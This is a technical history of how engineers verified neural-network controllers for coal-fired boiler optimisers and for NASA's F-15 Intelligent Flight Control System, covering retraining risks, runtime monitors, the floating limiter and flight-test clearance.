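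Kurd and Kelly's criteria show where GNOCIS was strong and where it was weak. They require a network to tolerate faulty inputs and produce no hazardous outputs. GNOCIS had sensor checks to catch faulty inputs and limits on settings to prevent hazardous outputs. The criteria also require the network to compute the intended function, but the only evidence that GNOCIS did so came from tests. The hardest criterion for a retrained network to meet is that learning must not spoil previously correct answers. Kurd and Kelly suggest that one way to meet it is to allow learning during development and forbid it in service, which would rule out the main improvement in GNOCIS Plus.

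HSE was still working on the question two decades later. In a presentation for the regulator, Chambers (2025) proposed adapting established methods of industrial risk assessment to AI. One is the hazard and operability study, in which a team works through possible deviations from the intended operation. Another is layer of protection analysis, which examines the safeguards between a fault and an accident. The informal case for boiler optimisers had already taken this approach. Chambers describes the proposal as a possible first step towards a practical framework.

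### Retraining, rare conditions and slow damage

Acceptance tests for a new optimiser took from a day to a month, according to EPRI. Automatic retraining could make the results out of date soon afterwards. One solution would be to keep the old network in control while the new one runs on a stored set of past conditions, and to compare their recommended settings as well as their predictions. Under the most common arrangement EPRI found, the supplier could also log in at any time and alter the system, after consulting the station's staff or under an agreed procedure.

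A network trained only on the last three or four months of data may also lose what it had learned about rare conditions, such as an unusual coal or a failed mill. The longer an optimiser runs the boiler, the more of the data comes from the settings it selects. Nabney and colleagues recommend monitoring how unfamiliar the inputs are, so that the system can identify predictions likely to be unreliable. Two utilities that burned lignite, a low-grade coal, told EPRI that optimisers could not cope with its frequent changes in quality. EPRI thought optimisers could cope with ordinary variation but accepted that a sudden, large change would require recalibration.

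Some kinds of damage are not represented in the model. Burning coal with too little air near the furnace walls can corrode the steel tubes that line them, and the damage may take months or years to show. If corrosion is neither one of the network's outputs nor covered by a limit, the optimiser will choose settings that slightly reduce NOx, however much corrosion they cause. The trips give no protection because the damage is gradual. Some station staff believed that optimisation also made more ash stick to the furnace walls and boiler tubes. EPRI found that such beliefs were mostly unproven, though it agreed that a badly formulated optimisation could have this effect. Turner and Mayes mention a model, still in development, that would use temperature readings from around the boiler to recommend settings that reduce overheating.

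Their report also describes conflicts between GNOCIS and other equipment. Tilting the burners down generally reduces both NOx and unburned carbon, but it can make the steam too cool, which lowers the efficiency of the whole unit. Extra air can help GNOCIS meet its targets but make the electrostatic precipitator, which removes ash from the flue gas, less effective. Engineers addressed the steam problem by adding steam temperature to the model, and they could use the emissions monitor's reading to limit the excess air. Both fixes are sensible, but engineers can make them only after noticing the conflict.

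### Whether the gains lasted

EPRI's 2005 review estimated that optimisers had been installed on 280 to 300 American coal-fired units and that only 35 to 45% of those units still used one. The estimate is approximate because it is based on conversations with 15 utilities that ran about 100 of the units. GNOCIS did worse than most optimisers. Of its roughly 20 installations, only the one at Gulf Power's Lansing Smith station was still running.

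Poor performance was only part of the reason stations abandoned their optimisers. Many had installed them to avoid buying other pollution controls, and later regulations made them buy those controls anyway. New equipment or a different coal also meant recalibrating the model, which utilities thought too expensive. Advisory systems were especially easy to abandon. All of the roughly 65 units that had installed Ultramax, an optimiser that did not use a neural network and never ran in closed loop, had stopped using it.

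The systems that stayed in use needed continuing attention, typically 10 to 20% of one engineer's time. Engineers successfully installed GNOCIS at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Kingston Unit 9, but the station stopped using it after its champion moved to another plant. Early trials could not reveal this kind of failure, and a two-year closed-loop evaluation of a neural optimiser came only much later.

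## The first F-15 phase and the monitors built for learning networks, 1999 to 2007

NASA began flying neural networks on an F-15 fighter in 1999. The aircraft had no equivalent of the automatic trips that protected a coal-fired unit, so NASA's engineers needed evidence about the networks themselves. Because the first network's weights were fixed, the engineers could test it much like other software. Later networks were to learn online, so researchers built monitors that assess a network while it learns.

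The flights were part of the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) programme, which ran until 2009. According to NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), the programme was meant to help a pilot keep control and land after a major system failure or combat damage. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) count at least 10 aircraft with major flight-control failures over the previous 30 years, and more than 1,100 deaths, in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a process guide written for the programme.

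NASA's Dryden and Ames centres worked with Boeing, the Georgia Institute of Technology, West Virginia University and the Institute for Software Research. They used a heavily modified F-15 with canards (small control surfaces ahead of the wings), nozzles that could redirect the engines' thrust, and digital flight controls. Moving the canards changes the airflow over the wings, so the team could use them to simulate wing damage. The team also aimed to develop procedures for verifying and validating flight-critical neural networks.

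### Estimating the aircraft's behaviour in flight

The first design, called Generation I, relied on the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, numbers that describe how strongly a force or turning moment on the aircraft responds to one variable. One derivative, for example, gives the change in pitching moment for each degree that the stabilator, the F-15's movable tailplane, moves. A controller with accurate derivatives can calculate how far to move each surface, but damage to the aircraft changes the derivatives.

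Generation I was meant to keep them up to date in flight. A fixed network supplied values based on wind-tunnel data. A parameter identification program estimated the actual values from the aircraft's recent motion. A second network, with online learning, learned the differences between the two at various flight conditions. The controller would then use

derivative = wind-tunnel value + learned correction

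This is indirect control. (NASA's fact sheet reverses the labels, calling this design direct at one point and the later one indirect.) A control law called SOFFT turned the derivatives into commands. Ten times a second, it solved a Riccati equation, which finds the feedback gains that best balance tracking error against control effort for a given model of the aircraft. Errors in the model's derivatives can therefore produce poor gains. If the derivatives understate the stabilator's effect, for example, the controller may move it too far and make the aircraft oscillate.

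The learning network was of a type called dynamic cell structures. It consists of nodes, each representing a region of the data. When a measurement arrives, the network finds the closest node and moves it, along with its neighbours, towards the measurement:

new position = old position + learning rate × (measurement − old position)

At a learning rate of 0.1, a node at 2.0 moves to 2.1 when the measurement is 3.0. The network also links nodes that respond to the same data. Links grow stronger with use and otherwise decay, and the network removes those that become too weak. Its structure therefore changes as it learns, so the Georgia Tech proofs, which assume a fixed structure, do not apply to it. Mackall and colleagues were particularly concerned about the borders between regions, where the network could select the wrong node. They asked testers to examine the entire border, not only its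 corners and midpoints.

### What flew in 1999 and 2003

The 1999 flights used only the fixed network. At first it received live flight data, but its outputs went only to recording equipment. NASA then connected it to the SOFFT controller. Tech Briefs, a NASA engineering magazine, reported in 2003 that this combination achieved level-one handling, the best of three grades, and that the pilot could switch quickly back to conventional control. The team made 15 flights, at speeds from Mach 0.6 to 0.9 at 15,000 feet and from Mach 0.85 to 1.4 at 35,000 feet.

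FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported in 1999 that the aircraft overshot slightly in pitch and that some pilots thought it "a bit sloppy". It also reported that the software could relearn how to fly the aircraft six times a second. According to NASA's fact sheet, however, the flights validated only the parts of the system that did not learn.

Parameter identification came next. Smith, Moes and Morelli (2003), in *Real-Time Stability and Control Derivative Extraction From F-15 Flight Data*, reported how well a program could estimate the derivatives during flight. For pitch, the program fits an equation of this kind to the last few seconds of data:

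pitching moment = c0 + c1 × angle of attack + c2 × pitch rate + c3 × stabilator angle

The coefficients c1, c2 and c3 are the derivatives. The program first separates the measurements into frequencies, which lets it discard constant sensor errors and high-frequency noise. Most estimates settled within a few seconds of a suitable manoeuvre. Some derivatives for rolling and yawing were less accurate because the aircraft's response was weak compared with the noise, according to a NASA brief by the same three engineers.

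A pilot's commands move several surfaces together, which also makes it difficult to estimate the effect of each one. Suppose the canards always move half a degree for each degree of stabilator. If a degree of stabilator has an effect of 10 units and a degree of canard an effect of 4, the data give only the combined effect, 12 units per degree of stabilator. The engineers dealt with such cases by replacing half of the derivatives with predicted values. But if the canards fail, the combined effect falls to 10, and a program that still uses 4 for the canards will calculate 8 for the stabilator, attributing the damage to a healthy surface. These estimates still predict the response to the pilot's usual commands, but they would cause errors in a controller that moved the surfaces separately.

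Emami and colleagues date the flights with online identification to 2003 and note that the flight controls did not fully use the identified models. According to Skytrailer, an aviation website, Generation I flew in open loop, meaning that its estimates were not used to control the aircraft.

The most likely reason is that the engineers had no reliable way to reject bad estimates. They had written automatic confidence tests to select the estimates the network should learn from, based on each estimate's calculated variance and how strongly the aircraft was responding. In 2003 Smith and colleagues judged the estimation good enough for use on board but called the tests "moderately successful". In 2006 Tech Briefs described the tests as only "marginally successful" and in need of refinement before an IFCS could use them. In closed loop, a bad estimate that passed the tests could have altered the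 gains within about a tenth of a second. Jacklin and colleagues warn that a learning failure in this kind of system can cause large fluctuations in the commands and possibly loss of control.

NASA also had less reason to continue with Generation I because its ultimate goal was the direct controller planned for the second phase. NASA explains that the network in that design reduces the difference between the desired and actual response without identifying the cause, so the controller requires no parameter estimation.

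### Verifying the fixed network

The network that flew in 1999 had to reproduce a large set of wind-tunnel tables about 40 times a second, using less than 512 kilobytes of permanent memory. Mackall and colleagues reprint a specification that lists 44 outputs, calculated by small networks with three to five inputs each. The largest error in any derivative had to stay below about 15% of that derivative's range, and the average error below 5%.

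These limits allow errors large enough to reverse the predicted effect. If a derivative ranges from −1 to 1, an error of 15% of the range is 0.3, so a true value of 0.1 could come out as −0.2. The network's accuracy therefore could not establish that the aircraft was safe unless engineers also showed that the controller tolerated such errors.

The specification required a test with data not used in training. The guide includes samples of the training and test data for one coefficient. At Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, the training values at sideslip angles of 2 and 5 degrees are 0.000371 and 0.00093. The test value at 3.5 degrees is 0.00065, their average. Other test values in the sample are also close to the averages of their neighbours, so they probably came from interpolation in the same tables. Such a test can show that the network behaves smoothly between its training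 points, but it cannot reveal errors in the tables.

The specification also limited the network's inputs and required tests of its response to sensor errors:

| Input | Permitted range | Variation in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.2 to 1.6 | ±0.04 |
| Altitude | 5,000 to 50,000 feet | ±500 feet |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 14° or 20°, depending on speed and altitude | ±2° |
| Sideslip angle | 0° to 10°, ignoring direction | ±2° |
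| Stabilator | −30° to 15° | ±4° |
| Canards | −35° to 5° | ±4° |
| Rudder | 0° to 30°, ignoring direction | ±4° |
| Ailerons | −40° to 40° | ±4° |

The software replaces an input outside its permitted range with the nearest limit. This prevents wild outputs but can hide a problem. For example, when the angle of attack is 25 degrees, the network returns plausible derivatives that apply to an angle of 20 degrees or less. Ignoring the direction of sideslip saves memory but assumes that the aircraft's left and right sides behave alike, which may be untrue after damage to one wing.

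Engineers had to apply the variations at two flight conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet. Changing one input at a time in the specified steps takes about 120 runs per condition, while trying every combination would take 3.7 billion. They also had to double and halve three of the most important derivatives and show that the aircraft kept acceptable handling and adequate stability margins. This last test is stronger evidence than the accuracy test because it shows how an error affects the aircraft, but it does not cover a derivative with the wrong sign.

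Further testing ranged from desktop simulation to hardware-in-the-loop tests, and pilots evaluated the handling. According to the guide, engineers should also confirm that the weights are unaltered when they load the network into a new system, and should not take a low average error to mean that the network has learned adequately over the whole flight envelope.

Most of this evidence depends on the weights staying the same. For dynamic cell structures, Mackall and colleagues could suggest only a few checks, such as comparing versions of the software, inspecting plots of the output and testing each module of the code. They left methods for verifying online learning to further research.

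### Error bars for a learning network

In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann describe a program that calculates error bars around a network's output while the network learns. They built it for the direct controller of the second phase. The program takes a Bayesian approach, giving the weights a probability distribution that it derives from the training data and the network's current parameters.

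In this controller the output is a weighted sum of known signals, which makes the standard formula for its uncertainty simple. If b is the list of signals and C is the covariance matrix of the weights, which records how uncertain each weight is and how their errors are related, then

output variance = bᵀCb

Take a network with two weights whose variances are 0.04 and 0.01 and whose errors are unrelated. With signals of 1 and 2, the output variance is

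1² × 0.04 + 2² × 0.01 = 0.08

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.28. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends about 0.55 either side of the output, so an output of 1.0 would have error bars from 0.45 to 1.55. To predict a noisy measurement, the program must also add the variance of the noise.

The covariance between the errors in the weights can matter as much as their individual variances. If two weights have errors with a covariance of −0.015, the errors tend to have opposite signs. For signals of 1 and 2, they partly cancel and the output variance falls to 0.02, but for signals of 1 and −2 they reinforce each other and it rises to 0.14. Such a covariance can arise after a flight without persistent excitation, in which the two signals rose and fell together. The error bars can warn the pilot when a new manoeuvre depends on a combination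 of weights that the network has not learned.

Gupta and Schumann tested the program in three simulated runs of an F-15, with a pilot command 1.5 seconds after the start of each. In the undamaged aircraft, the error bars widened slightly while the network adapted and then narrowed. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at the time of the command, at a different angle each time. The network made much larger corrections and the error bars were much wider. The worse failure brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, where the output swung widely and confidence was very low. It is encouraging that confidence was low when the aircraft was in danger, but this result comes from only three runs.

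The program has no alarm threshold, so someone has to decide how wide the error bars may become. In *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues propose sending the information to a flight-control planner, which on the F-15 is the pilot. They do not explain how a pilot struggling with a damaged aircraft would use it.

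### Detecting unfamiliar data

While error bars describe the network's output, a novelty detector can examine its input data for patterns unlike those of normal flight. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues describe one they developed at West Virginia University for the dynamic cell structures of Generation I. It uses support vector data description, which needs examples of normal flight but none of failures.

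In its simplest form, the method finds the smallest sphere that encloses the normal data. If the sphere has centre a and radius R, the detector accepts a new point z when

‖z − a‖² ≤ R²

Normal flight data rarely form a neat sphere, so the method replaces ordinary distance with a measure of similarity, K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²). K is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones, and the width s sets how quickly it falls. The test becomes

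1 − 2 Σ αi K(z, xi) + Σ αi αj K(xi, xj) ≤ R²

where the xi are examples of normal flight and the αi are weights that add up to 1. Most of the weights are zero, so only the examples on the boundary matter.

With two normal points, at 0 and 1, and a width of 1, both weights are one half and R² is 0.32. The left side of the formula is 0.13 for a new point at 0.5, which the detector accepts, and 1.30 for a point at 2, which it rejects. With a width of 0.3, R² rises to 0.5, but the left side for the point at 0.5 rises to 1.38, so the detector rejects that point even though it lies midway between two normal ones. The designer's choice of width can therefore determine whether the same data raise an alarm.

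Liu and colleagues drew the boundary from 800 data points collected in one 40-second simulation of normal flight. They then ran two failure simulations of about 10 seconds each, at 20 data points per second, with the damage occurring halfway through. The left stabilator locked at 3 degrees in one, and the right aileron lost half its surface in the other. The novelty measure rose after both failures, and rose more after the aileron damage, which they considered more serious. They did not give a numerical threshold and wrote that designers would need to set one through testing in each application.

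*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* addresses false alarms caused by brief disturbances that look unusual. It distinguishes these from failures by the degree of novelty and how long the novelty lasts. It also introduces a validity index, which measures confidence in each output of the learning network.

Liu and colleagues wanted the detector to keep abnormal or unreliable data out of the network. But data from a newly damaged aircraft are also abnormal, and the network has to learn from them to adapt to the damage. The detector's distance measure alone cannot distinguish damage from a faulty sensor, so a usable system needs other information, such as a comparison between duplicate sensors.

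### Watching whether learning settles

The same group built a monitor to show whether the network was settling after a failure. In *Lyapunov Analysis of Neural Network Stability in an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Yerramalla, Fuller and colleagues (2003) had already applied Lyapunov's method to the network mathematically. The monitor uses the same idea during operation, calculating quantities that should fall towards zero as the network learns.

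Liu and colleagues used four such quantities but did not publish their formulas. In general terms, the quantities compare distances within the network with distances in the data it is trying to represent. A simple measure of this sort, which Mackall and colleagues give for assessing a related type of network, is the average distance from each data point to its closest node:

V = (1/N) Σ ‖xi − closest node to xi‖

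With nodes at 1 and 3 and data points at 1.1, 2.9 and 3.2, V is about 0.13. If a failure then moves the last two points to 5.0 and 5.2, V jumps to 1.43 and falls again as the nodes move towards the new data.

In both simulated failures, the four quantities showed no large spikes in normal flight but rose sharply when the damage occurred. After the stabilator locked, they approached zero within about 50 data points, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer to fall after the aileron was damaged. Liu and colleagues set no numerical threshold for the monitor, so an engineer had to judge from the plots whether the network had adapted well enough. They suggested saving computing time by switching the monitor off in flight conditions already considered safe.

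A sharp rise in the monitored value does not show whether the network will recover, because a network that is about to adapt can at first look the same as one that is about to fail. The pilot may have to wait several seconds to find out. A falling value is not a Lyapunov proof either, because the monitor measures only the motion that occurs. Liu and colleagues therefore call the quantities "Lyapunov-like".

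### False alarms, missed failures and the meaning of confidence

The researchers tested all three monitors in simulation. Of the checks described here, researchers have reported flight results only for the simpler confidence tests on the estimated derivatives, and those tests needed refinement.

Neither Gupta and Schumann nor Liu and colleagues report a false-alarm rate. The rate would have to be very low, because a monitor that checks the data 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, the pilot will get one every 50 seconds on average. The simulated failures of Liu and colleagues include about 200 data points from before the damage. Even if none of these had caused a false alarm, and the points were independent, the result would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%, or about one false alarm every three seconds. Requiring ten unusual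 points in a row would prevent many false alarms but would delay every real alarm by half a second.

The boundary for normal flight also came from one 40-second run, so a steep turn at another speed might fall outside it and raise a false alarm. More training data would reduce false alarms, but it would also enlarge the region that the detector accepts, and a mild failure could then fall inside it.

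Some failures produce no unusual data at first. Gupta and colleagues simulated a canard failure at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The pilot made a series of pitch commands at around the same time, and these commands made the failure apparent and caused the network to adapt. A surface that jams near its current position in steady flight may have little effect until the pilot next needs it, and the error bars can stay narrow until then.

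A network can also converge to wrong values. In the earlier example, parameter identification attributed a canard failure to a healthy stabilator. If the learning network received that estimate, it could learn the wrong values accurately, and the Lyapunov-like quantities would still fall to zero, because they measure how well the network represents its data, whether or not the data are correct.

Bayesian error bars have a similar limitation. In the standard formula with a fixed noise level, the variance depends on how much relevant data the network has received, not on whether its predictions were correct. In the two-weight example, if signals of 1 and 2 occur ten times and the noise variance is 0.02, the output variance falls from 0.08 to about 0.002, even if every measurement contradicts the network's assumptions. Re-estimating the noise from recent errors would help, but gathering those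 errors after a sudden failure takes time.

Even a correct and confident network may leave an aircraft harder to fly. Gupta and colleagues approximated the F-15's pitch response with a simple model before the failure and again after the network had fully adapted to it. The damping ratio, which describes how quickly oscillations fade, fell from 1.1 to 0.63, and the natural frequency fell from 2.9 to 2.02 radians per second. The effective delay rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds. The simple model also fitted the damaged aircraft less well. They considered the extra delay small, but by these figures the aircraft was slower to respond and less damped. The error bars don't measure these changes or show whether the actuators have enough movement left for the next manoeuvre.

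There is also no obvious way to respond to low confidence. In the canard simulation, the error bars were widest just after the failure became apparent and narrowed as the network learned. Switching the network off whenever confidence was low would have removed it before it could help, but leaving it on would have let uncertain corrections reach the control surfaces. Engineers choosing between these risks would need to simulate many failures with and without the network and record how often each level of confidence preceded a loss of control. For the flights that began in 2006, NASA protected the aircraft with a limiter that restricted the network's commands without using any measure of confidence.

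## Clearing a learning controller for flight on the F-15, 2005 to 2008

The network in the F-15's second phase updated its weights 80 times a second in flight, so NASA could not test one finished set of weights as it had in 1999. The engineers instead set out to show that the flight computers could keep any command from the network, however wrong, from hurting the pilot or overloading the airframe. NASA held the critical design review in September 2004 and expected to fly a year later, but the flights began in early 2006. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team tested an improved version of the controller, Generation 2a.

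### One processor beside four redundant computers

The F-15 had no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Four flight control computers worked in parallel, so the others could outvote one that failed. A spare research processor in each computer ran the dynamic inversion controller. The network needed more computing power, so the team put it in a separate computer, the Airborne Research Test System. Engineers call this arrangement single-string because there is no second copy of the network to check the first against. Larson and colleagues write that it simplified the hardware and software but added risk.

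Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, give the software in the four flight computers the most critical grade, Level A, and the network's software Level B. They assume that the network's signals could go hard over at any time. This assumption covers failed chips, programming mistakes and bad learning, since the flight computers can stop a wrong command without identifying the cause.

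The project also tried to establish stability with Lyapunov methods. Burken and Larson call the attempt "not conclusive", but Larson and colleagues state that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounded errors and weights. Both statements can be true, because the proof depends on assumptions about delays, actuators and vibration that a real F-15 may not satisfy.

The designers also restricted the network itself. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the version that flew in 2006 as three small networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, with 23 weights in total. Each weight had upper and lower limits, and dead zones stopped the learning when errors were small. To set the dead zones, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator and made each zone 20% larger than the errors they saw. Bosworth,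 in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, calls the result a "limited authority system".

### Requirements for stability and structural vibration

Boeing programmed the flight computers and worked on validating the requirements, which covered stability, structural vibration, handling and nonlinear behaviour. The vibration requirement concerns the interaction between the controller and the bending airframe, an interaction the stability proof leaves out. If the controller's gain is too high at the airframe's natural frequency, the vibration grows.

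The vibration requirement conflicted with the purpose of the project. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report that the first design had very high gains and coped well with simulated failures, mainly because of the baseline controller, but did not have enough margin against vibration. When the engineers lowered the gains to obtain that margin, the aircraft became much harder to protect against failures, and the network had to contribute far more. The safety case therefore depended more heavily on the network, which was the hardest part to verify.

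The engineers had also tuned the original baseline gains for stability, vibration and command following only in an undamaged aircraft, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005). Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain that a learned weight on an error signal is mathematically equivalent to a change in the baseline gain for that signal. If the baseline gain is 4 and the weight adds 2, the loop behaves as if its gain were 6, which would use up a vibration margin that allowed a 50% increase. The limits on the weights restrict this effect, but engineers have to check the margins at those limits as well as at the starting values.

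The engineers first concentrated on reducing the jolt after a failure and making the aircraft follow its reference model again. Piloted simulations showed that reducing cross-coupling, in which a pitch command also makes the aircraft roll, was more important. The simulations served as validation because they led the team to correct the requirements themselves. The engineers then replaced part of the yaw controller and gave the network explicit connections between the axes.

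Bomben and colleagues admit that the design needed a lot of tuning, often in the piloted simulator, and that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The team tuned the controller on particular jammed surfaces and changes in stability, so passing tests on those failures is weaker evidence that it could handle others. The project also gave up supersonic flight because of design difficulties and limited resources. The final flight envelope ran from 15,000 to 35,000 feet and up to Mach 0.95.

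### From Simulink to the flight hardware

The engineers designed the network as a block diagram in Simulink, a graphical modelling program, and used another tool to translate it automatically into the C programming language. To check the translation, the model's developer supplied a check-case, a set of inputs with the outputs that the model should produce. The team ran it in three stages:

1. It ran the check-case in Simulink, on the machine that would generate the code.
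2. It ran the generated C code on an ordinary computer and compared the outputs.
3. It compiled the code for the flight hardware and ran it in a hardware-in-the-loop test, with a PC imitating the aircraft's data links.

Each stage isolates a different source of error. For example, if the outputs agree in the second stage but not in the third, the fault is probably in the flight computer, its operating system or its connections to the aircraft.

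The final results could never match exactly, because the network calculated with 64-bit numbers and the aircraft's data links carried 16-bit ones, so the team accepted differences within a tolerance. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so a roll rate between −300 and 300 degrees per second would be rounded to steps of about 0.01 degrees per second. For a learning controller, the tolerance must allow for the length of the run, because small input differences can accumulate in the weights.

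A successful check-case shows that the flight computer reproduces the design for those inputs. It cannot reveal a mistake in the design, because the mistake would appear in all three stages. It also covers only one learning history, so the team needed wider tests of how the network behaved.

### Scripted tests and discrepancy reports

NASA's formal test plan listed the requirements as "shall" statements, each describing something the system must do. For every statement, the team wrote a procedure with a simulation script that supplied the inputs and recorded the outputs. The test conductor and a witness both marked each result as pass or fail. The scripts made the tests faster and easier to repeat.

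Engineers compared the all-software simulation with the flight hardware, ran each network with and without failures, and examined the effects of system faults. Pilots assessed the handling and the jolt when the network disengaged. In one comparison, a script moved the stick and pedals one way and then the other in each axis, and engineers compared the aircraft's motion, control-surface positions and network commands.

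Engineers recorded each failed test in a discrepancy report and classified it as a required fix, a minor limitation or something that a change in procedure could avoid. No failure was serious enough to stop the testing and force the team to rebuild the flight program. The engineers corrected some discrepancies by changing a configuration file, then repeated selected tests. They left others uncorrected because they considered them minor and fixing them would have required a new program. Before the 2006 flights, pilots in Boeing's hardware-in-the-loop simulator had also found several places where the cockpit controls departed from the specification, and the project accepted these departures to save resources.

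The configuration files deserve as much scrutiny as the program because they set the gains, dead zones and limits on the weights. Changing a file could therefore alter how the controller learned, even if the code stayed the same. To guard against a corrupted file, the flight computers recalculated its checksum, a number derived from the file's contents, and locked out the research mode if it did not match. This check could not detect a bad gain that an engineer had deliberately entered.

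The cockpit menus allowed about 450 combinations of settings, too many to test fully, so the team approved only a small subset for the 2006 flights. Engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button presses. Control room staff approved each selection beforehand and confirmed it afterwards from the aircraft's instruments.

### Why fixed limits could not stop a hardover

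The team worried most about a hardover from the network, which could overload the structure and subject the pilot to violent acceleration. The project's pilot required that disengaging the network change the vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g, and the sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g, from trimmed flight. For comparison, a pilot feels 1 g in level flight.

The original monitor used fixed limits on quantities such as angle of attack, rotation rates, acceleration, speed and altitude. If any of them went outside its limits, the flight computers switched back to the conventional controller. The pilot could choose between two sets of limits, a narrower one that allowed roll rates up to 75 degrees per second and a wider one that allowed up to 300.

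In a simulated pitch-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not disengage the network. Larson and colleagues considered both results unacceptable.

The 6 g figure does not match the paper's table of limits, which gives 2.1 g for the narrower envelope and 5 g for the wider one. The figures would agree if the table measured the change from level flight, since 5 g above the normal 1 g is 6 g. This would also explain how a pilot could fly a 3 g turn within the narrower envelope. It is only a possible explanation, though, and anyone reusing the limits would need to check what the table measures. The conclusion about the monitor holds either way, because the acceleration rose another 4.5 g after the disengagement.

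Lowering the acceleration limit would have helped with pitch hardovers but would also have prevented ordinary manoeuvres. The underlying difficulty is that by the time a bad command pushes acceleration past a limit, the control surfaces have moved and the aircraft is already rotating.

### The floating limiter

The team solved this by monitoring the network's commands directly with a floating limiter. The limiter ran in the redundant flight computers, so a fault in the network's computer could not disable it. Larson and colleagues cite *Design of safety monitor schemes for a fault tolerant flight control system* (Perhinschi, Napolitano and colleagues, 2006) for the limiter's design.

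The limiter places a window around each of the network's three commands. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators can follow. The window continually re-centres on the command, but only at a set speed called the drift rate. If the command moves quickly in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter lets it rise or fall only at the drift rate. The limiter also immediately signals the network to stop learning and starts a persistence counter. If the command stays at the edge too long, the flight computers disengage the network. They also disengage it immediately if the command goes beyond a fixed outer range.

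The learning stop prevents the build-up of error that affected the cruise control on the steep hill.

The network's commands are angular accelerations, in degrees per second squared. Larson and colleagues give these settings for an aircraft with one stabilator jammed at its trim position:

| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window size (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Outer range (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |
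| Time at the edge before disengagement (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Drift rate before the failure (deg/s³) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Drift rate during the transition (deg/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Drift rate afterwards (deg/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |

If a pitch hardover starts from zero and the window extends 52 either side of its centre, the limiter stops the command at 52 and disengages the network 0.1 seconds later. In that time the window's edge moves by only 0.1 if the hardover comes before a failure, 5 if it comes during the transition and 9 if it comes afterwards. The flight computers so never receive a command above about 61, although the outer range alone would have allowed 300.

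The drift rate has to change because the network needs little authority in an undamaged aircraft and much more after a failure. Suppose the network needs a steady pitch command of 100 to compensate for a jammed stabilator. The window's centre has to move to 48 before its upper edge reaches 100, which takes 48 seconds at a drift rate of 1 but about one second at 50. The engineers allowed three seconds for the transition before the final drift rate applied.

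With the floating limiter, the simulated hardovers peaked at about 2.3 g, which is 1.3 g above level flight and well within the pilot's limit of a 2 g change. When a monitor tripped, the flight computers faded back to the conventional controller over one second to avoid another jolt.

The window somewhat restricted how the pilot could fly, because a fast pull on the stick could make the network's commands change faster than the window could move. Larson and colleagues considered this a reasonable compromise, since pilots could still make ordinary manoeuvres such as steadily tightening turns.

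The design limits its use outside these tests. The drift rates depended on the type and size of the failure, and the computers had this information because they had created the failure. After real damage, another system would have to identify the failure before the limiter's settings could be selected, even though the direct controller's attraction was that it did not need information about the cause of an error.

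The limiter also does not detect a wrong command that grows slowly. At the final pitch setting, a command that increased by slightly less than 90 per second would never reach the edge of the window, yet it would reach the outer range of 300 in a little over three seconds. Until then, the aircraft would depend on the pilot, the fixed envelope limits and the limits on the weights. The simulations that Larson and colleagues describe used hardovers, not gradual errors.

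### Simulating the structural loads

A jammed surface can strain the airframe even when the network works properly, because the other surfaces take up unusual positions to compensate. In an example from Bomben and colleagues, the left stabilator jams 4 degrees from its trim position. The right stabilator moves 3 degrees further and the ailerons deflect by more than 5 degrees in opposite directions to keep the aircraft flying straight.

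The engineers estimated the loads with a model that McDonnell Douglas had built for an earlier programme, which predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the aircraft. They had hoped to run it on board and disengage the network whenever a load was too high, but the flight computers did not have enough memory. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model was also not accurate enough for this. Instead, the team used it to decide beforehand which conditions were safe to fly and to monitor the loads from the control room.

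For each flight condition, a program simulated demanding manoeuvres: full rolls with the stick halfway over, 4 g turns and 3 g roll reversals. It injected a hardover during the manoeuvre, calculated the resulting loads, and then repeated the run with the hardover half a second later. A 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. The flight computers checked the network's commands 80 times a second, so these runs covered 40 of 1,600 possible starting moments. Half-second intervals are probably short enough for a steady turn, but in a roll at 75 degrees per second the aircraft rotates almost 38 degrees between one injection and the next.

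The team would not fly a condition if any load exceeded 80% of the design limit load, the highest load that the structure should meet in service. The remaining 20% allowed for errors in the model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller. For the 2006 flights, the limit had been 70%. Larson and colleagues report two cases in which the hardover came ten seconds or more after a simulated failure in level flight:

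| Simulated failure | Limiter | Peak vertical acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Forward-fuselage load, as a share of the design limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard feedback reversed and halved | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |
| Canard feedback reversed and halved | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% |
| Left stabilator jammed at trim | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |
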